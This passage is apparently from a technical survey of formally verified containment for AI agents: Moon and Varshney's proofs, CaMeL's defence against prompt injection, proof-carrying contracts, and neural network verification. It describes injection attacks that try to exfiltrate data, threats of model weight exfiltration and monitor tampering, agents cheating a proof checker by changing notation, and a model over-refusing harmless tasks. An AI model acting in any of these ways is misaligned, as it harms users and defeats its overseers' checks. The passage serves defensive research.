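The pipeline withholds the code from the step that produces the property, so that the AI doesn't just restate what the code does. That step receives only a description of the interface and a prewritten template with fields such as files read and tools called. A later step receives the code but cannot weaken the property. Moon and Varshney express this separation as a conditional mutual information of zero, meaning that, given the interface, the template and the AI's parameters, the property carries no further information about the code. This is true by construction, but it doesn't rule out that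 the AI learned PocketFlow's code from its training data, since the project has been public since 2024.

Each specification then has to pass three gates before the final verification:

- Resolution: Dafny must be able to read the files and check their types within 30 seconds.
- Vacuity: The pipeline strips the proof down to almost nothing, and verification must fail. If an empty proof succeeds, the specification demands too little.
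- Discrimination: An AI inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file, and verification must again fail.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline twice on each of two agent programs, once with the code withheld and once with it provided. One program reads files, and the other looks up documents and uses them to answer questions. Every path through both programs passed all three gates and the final verification, which took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes).

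For the file-reading program, withholding the code made little difference. The AI that saw the code added a few details from it, such as which node runs first, but its specification was still meaningful. The template already had a field for files read, so it suited this program well.

The document program keeps a list of the documents it has read and may read only approved ones, but the template had no field for documents. Without the code, the AI used the field for tool calls and treated reading a document as calling a tool. The wording was odd, but the AI proved a useful rule that every document read must be on the approved list.

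When it had the code, the AI noticed that documents are not tools and left the list of tool calls empty at every step. The safety rule requires every tool call on the list to be approved. An empty list satisfies this rule vacuously, so the rule did not restrict which documents the agent read. This specification also passed every gate and the final verification.

The gates missed the problem because they test whether the proof depends on the framework's general structure, such as its step counter and history, but not whether each safety rule ever applies to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each list can contain at least one item in some reachable state. That would catch a list that is always empty, but not a rule about the wrong list.

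The experiment shows that a specification can pass Dafny and several automated checks while leaving the most important action unrestricted. Someone who knows what the program does therefore has to compare its effects with the rules. The experiment is too small to show how often such failures happen. It also gives little evidence that withholding the code stops an AI from writing a specification that merely restates it, because the AI that saw the code never did this.

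### Keeping every effect inside the interface

To extend the theorem to a running system, Moon and Varshney have to assume that every effect passes through the interface and appears in the model as an event. They call this *effect exclusivity*. If a node can open a network connection directly from Python, the request bypasses the framework, which then cannot block it.

Bugs in the layers below can also break this assumption. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw that let ordinary users take full control of Linux systems and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They therefore recommend running the verified framework inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the damage if something gets past the framework.

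They argue that their guarantee, unlike methods that depend on the model's training, does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true of the theorem, which already allows for the worst possible sequence of actions. It is less convincing for a deployed system, because a more capable AI is better at finding a way around the interface. In *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026), an AI agent found four serious, previously unknown bugs in the hypervisor that isolates virtual machines on Android phones, including some that could leak memory. A hostile agent with those skills would attack the software beneath the interface, which the proof does not cover.

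seL4 could supply much of what is missing here. If the AI ran in one compartment and the verified framework in another, with a single message channel between them, the kernel's proofs would rule out other routes through the software they cover. The two approaches fit together well, since the kernel controls where a message can go and the framework controls what happens when it arrives. Moon and Varshney did not build such a system. Their sandbox, operating system and hardware are all outside the proof.

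### When one action can do anything

Many coding agents can use a *shell*, which runs any command the agent types. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a general-purpose shell reduces the guarantee to whatever protection the shell provides. PocketFlow's four kinds of action are easy to cover in a proof, but Moon and Varshney have yet to show that the method works for frameworks with dozens of kinds.

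A list of banned commands can miss a harmless-looking command that starts a harmful script, so *Tether* (2026) judges commands by their effects. It runs each command in a temporary sandbox, monitors its requests to the operating system and compares them with a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It also tracks earlier actions, so it can forbid network access once the agent has read a sensitive file. Users can prove that a policy enforces a rule like this, but they still have to trust the sandbox to observe every relevant effect and the software to interpret those effects correctly.

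Tracking earlier actions matters even when the agent has no shell. In the PocketFlow example, the agent could read a confidential client list in /work/ and then put the clients' names into a web search. The policy allows both actions, but the names leave the computer. Moon and Varshney's theorem could support a stricter rule, since a policy can refer to the action's details and the framework's state, but someone would have to think of that rule.

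### Effects that depend on meaning

Moon and Varshney argue that the most serious threats from AI agents must cross a boundary. Their examples include copying a model's parameters to an outside server, making irreversible payments and tampering with monitoring systems. A proof can restrict such actions if the rule refers only to information available to the framework. For example, it can guarantee that no payment exceeds £100 or goes to an unlisted account, but not that the invoice behind the payment is genuine.

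They also rank safety methods by the range of situations their guarantees cover. Red-teaming is at the bottom because it covers only the cases people tried, and containment verification is at the top because it covers every action. This ranking is somewhat misleading because the methods can address different properties. For example, red-teaming can reveal that a model lies to its users, which containment verification would not detect.

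Like truthfulness and deception, manipulation is outside the method's scope. Suppose the agent has an approved tool for sending messages to the user. The framework can prove that the agent used this tool and sent the message only to that user. But if the message persuades her to copy the key file into the workspace, the agent's next request to read the file will satisfy the policy.

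## Checking each action by permission rules or by proofs the agent supplies

If a framework blocks every payment above £100, engineers must still decide how it should handle an agent's request to pay £80. The payment may be for the user's electricity bill, or a stranger may have asked for it in an email that the agent read. Engineers can write a permission rule for such cases in advance. They can also state a condition that must remain true, such as total spending staying within a budget, and require the agent to prove that each payment keeps it true.

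### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

In a *prompt injection* attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI will read, such as a web page or an email. A language model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions from either.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models to stop the email from changing the agent's plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which the agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting. The planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but none of the messages. It writes a program with three steps:

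- Read the messages in the channel.
- Have the second model extract Bob's address from them.
- Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

An interpreter then runs the program. The second model reads the messages but has no tools. If a message contains the order "send me all the files", it may mislead the second model, but that model can only return a wrong value for Bob's address and cannot add a step to the program.

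A wrong address can still do harm, because the attacker would receive the message. The interpreter therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and passes these labels on to anything computed from that value. Before each tool call, it runs a *policy*, a short Python function that examines the call and the labels and allows or denies the call. One policy might reject any address that came from the channel. Another might stop the agent from emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

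### What the protection costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel software. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted it so that a coordinating agent passes work to several specialised agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model, both without a defence and with CaMeL protecting every agent. They set no policies, so CaMeL protected the agents only by separating the plan from the data.

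| Model | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed, undefended | Harmless tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

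CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in this test CaMeL only made it less useful. But a benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the defence, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attacks succeeded against every leading model tested in a large public competition. Claude Fable 5 scored low partly because it often refused harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

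Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model has to finish its program before anyone has seen the data. If a tool's answer shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add it, but CaMeL can only follow branches already in the program. The strongest models lost the fewest tasks, presumably because they anticipate more of these steps.

Other researchers have tested CaMeL on the original AgentDojo. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL's released code stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL ran on GPT-4.1 with its policies switched on, and it let 0.2% of attacks succeed and completed 38% of the harmless tasks. Progent, which limits tool calls by programmable privilege rules, completed 78% of the harmless tasks in the same test but let 11.5% of attacks succeed.

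The low attack success rates without policies also depend on what the attackers try. In one category of tests in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), 138 of 141 attacks succeeded against CaMeL without policies. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

One attack got around the separation of plans from data. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that had a branch for every tool and carried out whatever instructions the file contained. An attacker who could edit the file could use any tool without changing the program. Any such separation seems unlikely to help here, because the user had asked the agent to treat the data as a plan.

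### Gaps in the tracking

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can fail to record that a value depends on untrusted data. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an email mentions a merger. If the email doesn't mention one, the line that changes the variable never runs, and the interpreter may label "no" as trusted even though it reveals something about the email. Garby and colleagues also define a stricter property, under which changing untrusted data must not alter what the agent visibly does. CaMeL doesn't have this property, because an attacker can still influence which of the planned branches the program takes.

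The protection can also fail when agents work together, as Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never showed this text to its own planning model, but included it in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added the email to its program.

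Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attack then succeeded on any of the five models, but the share of harmless tasks that GPT-5.5 completed fell from 73.2% to 66.0%.

CaMeL has no formal proof. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists machine-checked proofs of its information-flow protection as future work, and notes that CaMeL trusts the first prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues add a formal check of the program before it runs. Suppose a security team requires approval before its agent disconnects a computer from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues turn the agent's program into a finite set of states, and a tool called a *model checker* searches all of them for a path that disconnects a computer without approval. If it finds one, the planning model can repair the program before any tools are used. The check assumes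 that loops can repeat any number of times, so, like other sound abstractions, it may reject a safe program.

### What a permission system proves

Several other systems check an agent's calls against rules, and they verify different things. Moon and Varshney mention AgentSpec, which monitors rules while the agent runs, and VeriGuard, which verifies policy code that an AI has generated. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, describe three more:

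- FORGE applies rules to the history of an agent's calls. Its guarantee is that it enforces the rules it has, provided that every call passes through it and its records are accurate.
- Alignment Contracts, a language for limits on effects, budgets and disclosures, has a machine-checked theorem that whatever its monitor lets through satisfies the contract.
- For Cedar, a language for access rules, engineers prove properties of a mathematical model and test whether the real software behaves like the model.

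These results concern only whether the system enforces its rules correctly. Determining whether the rules prevent harm can be much harder. For example, it is easy to state that a self-driving car must not crash, but far harder to write a rule for accelerating, braking and steering that prevents every crash and still lets the car drive.

Rules that are easy to write often block harmless actions. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of approved payees on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. The test was small, with 20 pairs of tasks and attacks, and both models tested resisted all the attacks even without the list.

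### Making the agent supply the proof

George Necula's *proof-carrying code*, from 1997, is a way to avoid writing such rules. Someone who wants to run a program on another person's computer sends it with a proof that it follows the recipient's safety policy. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, so they don't need to trust the sender.

Ciliberto and colleagues apply this idea to each tool call that an AI agent makes. The people involved agree on a formal contract, and the agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passwords, money and documents that the contract covers. To use a tool, the agent must send a proof that the call will not break the contract. The Airlock carries out the call only if the proof is correct. Otherwise, the agent receives an error message and can try again.

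The agent supplies the proof because finding one can be hard, while checking one is mechanical. It can write the proof itself or get it from another AI or an ordinary proof tool. A weak prover will leave the agent unable to act, but a sound proof checker will still reject any forbidden call.

### A contract for a family trip

Ciliberto and colleagues use a travel contract as their example. A family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. Three clauses must hold at every moment:

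- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- Every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.

The Airlock holds the passport and a separate fee of 300 euros for the agency. It pays the fee when the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

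In the paper's example session, the agent first tries to book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Belvedere has no rating yet, so no proof is possible. The agent asks for a rating, gets a 5, asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It then books the Aurora, which has an 8, for one night at 900 euros. Next it reads an email falsely telling it to send the passport to another address. The Airlock blocks this because the address isn't the consulate's, so it doesn't need to recognise the email as an attack.

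### Deriving what the agent must prove

The Airlock works out the statement to be proved from the contract, a model of the tool and the information that the agent can see. Ciliberto and colleagues call this statement the *obligation*. For a call with input i, made when the agent sees v, it is:

For every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s), some s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C(s′)

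- A state s records everything relevant to the contract, such as the money committed so far. It is active while the contract is running.
- View(s) is the part of the state that the agent can see.
- C(s) means that the state satisfies all the clauses.
- D(i, s, s′) is the tool model. It means that a call with input i, starting in state s, may pass through or end in state s′.

The agent therefore has to prove that the call satisfies the contract regardless of what the tool does or what the agent cannot see. Without the requirement that some s′ exists, a call that the model doesn't cover at all would vacuously count as safe.

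Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book a second night at the Aurora, with the charge capped at 1,000 euros. According to the tool model, the booking either fails, which leaves the total at 900, or reserves the full cap, which raises the total to 1,900. Both totals are within the 2,000-euro limit. The hotel's rating is 8 and the passport stays where it is, so the agent can prove the obligation.

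If the cap is 1,200 euros, the model allows a total of 2,100. The obligation is then false, so a sound checker will reject any proof of it. The proof has to cover the highest charge the cap permits, even though the hotel might charge only 1,050. The agent can lower the cap to 1,100, which brings the total to exactly 2,000.

What the agent can prove also depends on what it can see. If the contract hid the running total, the agent could prove only that the total was at most 2,000. The total might already be 2,000, so the agent could not prove that any further booking was safe.

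The Airlock has to write the proof obligation itself, because an agent that could choose what to prove would choose something easy. Ciliberto and colleagues report that AI agents have cheated this way in another system that accepted proofs, by changing the notation so that a trivial proof passed.

The world can change while the agent looks for a proof. Between calls, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control step, which can wait, correct a problem or close the contract. The agent declares how many of these steps its proof allows for, and the proof must cover every state that could arise during them.

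The control step must also act early enough to keep the agent within its limits. Suppose an agent runs cloud computing jobs on a budget of 100 euros. The jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to 5 minutes, so the Airlock has to keep 10 euros in reserve for the shutdown. If it checks the bill once a minute, it must begin the shutdown when the bill exceeds 88 euros, because by the next check the bill could be above 90.

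### Two theorems about the contract

One theorem concerns the clauses. If the contract starts, every clause holds at every moment until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. This relies on four assumptions:

- The proof checker is sound.
- The tool models include everything that can happen to the state during a call.
- The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and keeps it in such states.
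- The Airlock runs as specified.

Like Moon and Varshney's proof, this one shows that if the clauses hold before a call or control step, they still hold after it. Spending therefore stays within the travel budget after any number of bookings, even though each proof covers only one booking.

The other theorem is that a contract of the standard form, such as the travel contract, ends in at most one of three ways. It may never start because its starting conditions aren't met. It may end in settlement, in which case the goal held when the payment began. Or the Airlock may terminate it for an agreed reason, such as the deadline. The family cannot withhold the fee once the agent has proved that the work is complete, and the agency cannot collect it before then.

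Neither theorem guarantees a successful trip. The agent could spend 1,900 euros on two nights and then find no room for the third at 100 euros. After 30 days the family would get its 300 euros back, but it might still have to pay for the two rooms.

### From obeying the contract to safety in the world

Both theorems are about the Airlock's records, but the family cares about its bank account. Ciliberto and colleagues add two conditions to connect the records to the account. *Fidelity* means that the records remain a true description of the world. *Adequacy* means that, if all clauses are satisfied, any world fitting that description is safe in the sense the parties intended.

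For payments, the Airlock can achieve fidelity by recording each payment before sending it. The following then holds for every payment:

amount charged ≤ limit given to the payment provider ≤ amount recorded

Adding up all the payments shows that the total charged is at most the total recorded, which the contract keeps at or below 2,000 euros. This limit depends on the order of these actions. If the Airlock recorded payments only when receipts arrived, its records would still show 900 euros while it waited for the receipt for the second booking. The agent could then prove that another 1,000 was affordable, and the family could end up paying 2,900.

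The payment provider also has to respect the limits, and the Airlock cannot prove that it will. If the provider lets charges exceed a limit by a small tolerance, the Airlock has to record the limit plus the tolerance. Similarly, an authentic hotel confirmation proves that the booking service issued it, but the hotel may still cancel the room.

Adequacy can fail even if every record is accurate. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. Their own travel contract has a similar gap. Its formal goal, as written, requires a booked hotel for each night but doesn't restrict where the hotels are, so three rooms in three different countries would satisfy it.

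As in Moon and Varshney's framework, the agent must also have no other way to act. The guarantee then holds for every agent. The remaining assumptions concern only the checker, the Airlock, the tools and the contract. Both parties can check remotely which software the Airlock is running.

### Experts for vague clauses

No formula can determine whether a hotel is good enough for a family. When the parties sign the contract, they therefore choose a procedure, called the *expert*, to decide such questions. The expert may be a person or a language model with a fixed prompt. In the travel contract, it is a model that rates hotels from their photos and reviews, and its verdict counts as true under the contract. The Airlock records each rating so that the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a better one.

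This makes a vague clause enforceable, but the proof shows only that the recorded rating is at least 7. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating from the model, much as an attacker writes a prompt injection. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the model on misleading examples and specifying what evidence it receives. Such tests can make manipulation harder, but they mean relying again on test results, which proofs were meant to replace.

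### The risks that remain

Ciliberto and colleagues list several other problems, including that one party may propose clauses that look fair but favour itself. They suggest that AI agents could help by explaining clauses in ordinary language and searching for outcomes that satisfy the contract but that nobody wants.

The agent may also fail to find a proof in time, or at a reasonable cost. Nothing unsafe happens then, but the work doesn't get done. Ready-made lemmas about common tools, such as one stating the maximum a payment tool can charge, could reduce many proofs to simple arithmetic.

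Privacy depends on where the agent's language model runs. If it runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent reads, even if every tool call has a proof. If a service breaks its promises, a deposit or insurance can compensate the family but cannot undo the harm.

A contract can also protect its parties while harming others. Reliable enforcement could help companies coordinate against their customers or make threats more credible. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts should require outside approval, but they don't specify who should give it.

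They have checked their theorems in Lean but have not tested the approach on a benchmark, so CaMeL's drawbacks are much better known. Ciliberto and colleagues say that an evaluation should count completed tasks as well as violations, because otherwise a system that refused everything would look perfect.

### When a fixed rule is better

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe rule based on the same information and tool models can allow more calls than the obligation does. For example, they compare their contract with a rule that caps each of the three nights at 600 euros. The cap keeps the total under 2,000, but it rejects a first night at 900 followed by two at 500, even though they total only 1,900.

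The comparison is a little unfair to fixed rules. A rule that adds the requested amount to the running total and compares the result with 2,000 would enforce the budget exactly as the proofs do. The ratings and the passport's recipient are just as easy to check, so a short program could enforce the whole travel contract without any proofs from the agent.

A fixed rule is better whenever a program can calculate the exact answer from the request and the records. It runs faster, and the agent doesn't need a prover. Engineers can also prove once that the rule is safe for every request, as Moon and Varshney did for their framework. A rule that is too strict may still be good enough if it rarely blocks acceptable actions or if a person can approve the ones it blocks.

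Proofs are useful when nobody can write an exact rule. Suppose a contract lets an agent install software only if the software never deletes a customer's records. No program can decide this correctly for all software, so any safe rule has to reject some harmless programs. An agent could still prove that the program it wants to install is harmless. Proofs can also save work when many contracts combine the same tools in different ways, because people can state each requirement directly instead of designing a new rule for each contract.

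Under the travel contract, a malicious email could persuade the agent to choose a worse hotel that still has a rating of 7, and the agent could prove that the booking satisfies every clause. CaMeL would keep the email away from the model that makes the plan. But its policies apply to one call at a time, so somebody would still have to add a running total to enforce the budget.

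## Neural networks inside a verified system

All these methods can let the AI request anything, because other software blocks requests that break a rule. That is not enough when the AI supplies the information the software relies on. If a network estimates a plane's position from a camera image and its estimate could be any position, a controller cannot use those estimates to keep the plane on the taxiway. The safety proof then needs to rely on some property of the network. Researchers can prove that property from the network's parameters, or assume it and look for other evidence that it holds.

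### Sending a range of inputs through a network

The property that researchers most often prove is *local robustness*, which means that no small change to a particular input alters the network's answer. For an image x₀ and a limit ε on how much each pixel value may change, the requirement is:

label(x) = label(x₀) for every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

There are far too many such images to test individually, so the verifier sends the whole range through the network at once. A typical neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

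Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b), where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. Then 2a − b is between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the output is also between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier computes these bounds for every neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the original label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network is robust at that input.

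The interval method is sound, but its bounds are often too loose to prove anything because an interval doesn't record how two numbers are related. For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but the method bounds each term separately between 0 and 1, so it returns a range from −1 to 1.

Tighter methods enclose each neuron's output between straight lines that depend on x. In this example ReLU(x) is just x, so the lines cancel and give exactly 0. If x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, ReLU bends at 0 and no single line fits it. It lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2, so the difference is between −0.5 and 0.5. That is half the width of the interval result but not exact. Splitting the range at 0 makes the result exact, because both terms are 0 when x is negative and both are x when it is positive. The best current verifiers use *branch and bound*, which computes bounds with lines, splits the problem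 wherever the bounds are too loose, and tries again.

### Collision avoidance and Reluplex

Splitting every ReLU neuron into two cases gives an exact answer, but a network with 300 of these neurons has up to 2^300 combinations of cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, which avoids most of the splits. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex first ignores the requirement that each neuron's output match the ReLU function, then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only when the repairs keep failing.

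One test case for neural network verification is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each piece of advice it can give. One property to verify is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Unlike local robustness, this property covers a whole class of situations that a pilot would recognise.

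Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on these networks, and three tools completed all of them. The tools proved that the networks met the requirement in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

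### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Its results varied widely from one kind of network to another:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
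| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Image classifiers, 100 labels | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Image classifier, 200 labels | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN had no difficulty with the largest network, VGG-16, but there were only 18 problems, and some allowed just one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN failed on more than a third of their problems. Like language models, they use attention layers, which multiply varying quantities together and are harder to enclose between lines. The α,β-CROWN team had contributed the transformer problems and the two mid-sized sets of image classifiers, and had filtered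 out the problems that a simpler method could easily prove, so 61.5% understates what the tool can do.

Training a network to be easier to verify usually lowers its accuracy. One image classifier trained this way labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that the label stays correct for 66% of all test images when each pixel value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57% and 35%.

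Eight of the thirteen verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and most came from a single tool with a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties, but those problems have almost no known counterexamples, so they would not expose a tool that approves false properties. ACT gave 10 wrong answers elsewhere. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no recorded mistakes in the main track. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write it over two months.

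### How far this is from a language model

VGG-16 has more parameters than the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but current language models have many billions. Memory is one limit on verifying larger networks, because standard verifiers keep the network's parameters and all the bounding lines on a single graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts methods from large-scale training to spread them over several processors. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an idea of the current reach for language models. It computes proven bounds for attention in the first two layers of GPT-2. These bounds describe how the model weighs the parts of its input near particular examples, and they don't restrict what it writes.

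*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that verifying such properties is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, even with more processors. Tools for large networks therefore usually rely on approximation and sometimes return "unknown".

Text also has no obvious equivalent of a small change to a pixel. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting the whole sentence can preserve it. A verifier could instead cover every possible prompt, but the number of prompts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all, and concludes that verification needs a set of inputs with structure that a formula can describe.

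Researchers supplied such a structure for the competition's sentence classifiers, which decide, for example, whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. A larger language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which is then reduced to 30 numbers. The researchers rephrased each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting points. The verifier then checked whether the classifier, which has 4,000 parameters, gives the same answer everywhere in the box. It found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence. Where the verifier does prove a box safe, someone may still phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the larger model that produces the numbers.

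Even if these problems were solved, local robustness would not make a network correct. A network that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and does the same for every slightly altered version of the image, is locally robust for that image. To prove that a network recognises stop signs, someone would have to define a stop sign in terms of pixels.

### Verifiers that show their work

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it, but users normally have to trust a report that no counterexample exists. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer note in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that these tools have more than 20,000 lines of code and that researchers have repeatedly found cases where they reported unsafe networks as safe.

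Some verifiers therefore output a proof. For example, a proof that the neuron ReLU(2a − b) from earlier never exceeds 1.2 has two cases. If the weighted sum is negative, the output is 0. Otherwise the output is 2a − b, and the proof lists a multiplier for each inequality, 2 for a ≤ 0.6 and 1 for −b ≤ −0.1. Multiplying and adding these gives 2a − b ≤ 1.1, so the output can't exceed 1.2. A proof for a whole network is a tree of such splits with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), checking such a proof takes little more than walking through the tree and adding up inequalities.

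These proofs can be enormous, because the number of splits may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A method that always produced short proofs would show that NP equals coNP, an unproven claim in computer science that most researchers expect to be false. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) looks for ways to shrink these proofs. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose merging neurons that behave alike, proving the property for the smaller network, and separately proving that the smaller network allows everything the original can do. They had not yet tested the idea.

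The proof checker must also be correct. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, has a checker written in C++ that uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends checkers that have been proved sound. *TorchLean* (2026) treats the fast verifier as an untrusted source of bounds, which a small Lean program then recomputes node by node. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, so most of its "proved" results still depend on trusting the tool.

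### Finding out what the rest of the system needs

Engineers rarely need a network to see correctly in every respect. They need the whole system to stay safe, and they can work backwards from that to what the network has to get right. The tool for this is the *assume-guarantee rule*, which joins the contracts of two components:

- If the assumption A holds, component M guarantees the property P.
- Component N guarantees A.
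- Therefore M and N together guarantee P.

Suppose a plane must stay within 8 metres of the taxiway's centre line, and a neural network estimates its position from camera images. The steering controller turns the plane back towards the line when the estimated distance exceeds 3 metres, and the plane can drift 2 metres further before the correction takes effect. If the estimate is wrong by at most e metres, the plane may be up to 3 + e metres out when the controller reacts and up to 5 + e metres out before it turns back. It therefore stays within 8 metres as long as e is at most 3.

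The engineers now have an exact requirement for the network, "be wrong by no more than 3 metres", and did not have to define what a taxiway looks like. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) automates the derivation of such requirements for a real taxiing system. It starts from the worst case, where the network's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong, and derives assumptions about the estimates that keep the plane safe if they hold.

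It remains to show that N guarantees A, which again raises the problem of defining a taxiway. A proof would have to cover every image the camera could take from each position. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) describes the lack of a mathematical model connecting position and image as a central challenge for such systems. For landing aircraft, it builds such a model from the geometry of the camera and attaches it to the network. Other researchers train a second network to generate images. One set of competition problems joins such a generator to a taxiing controller. The generator's inputs are the plane's distance from the line, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 problems in that set. The results cover every image the generator can produce from those inputs, but not images that only a real camera would produce.

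### TaxiNet and its confusion matrix

Boeing's experimental taxiing system uses TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses the complete system without proving anything about TaxiNet's parameters. It replaces the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each mistake.

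TaxiNet was run on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing, and its estimates were sorted into five zones for distance and three for heading. It picked the right distance zone 62% of the time and the right heading zone 70% of the time. Of the 7,035 images taken while the plane was heading straight, it classified 4,748 correctly, mistook 2,139 for a turn to one side and mistook 148 for a turn to the other. In the model, TaxiNet therefore classifies a straight heading correctly with probability 0.675 and mistakes it for a turn to one side or the other with probabilities 0.304 and 0.021.

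They combined these probabilities with simple rules for the controller and for the plane's movement. A model checker then calculated the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the line) or turns more than 35 degrees, which would make it hard to recover. The calculation takes less than a tenth of a second for runs of about 30 steps. A larger network would not slow it down, because the table's size depends only on the number of zones.

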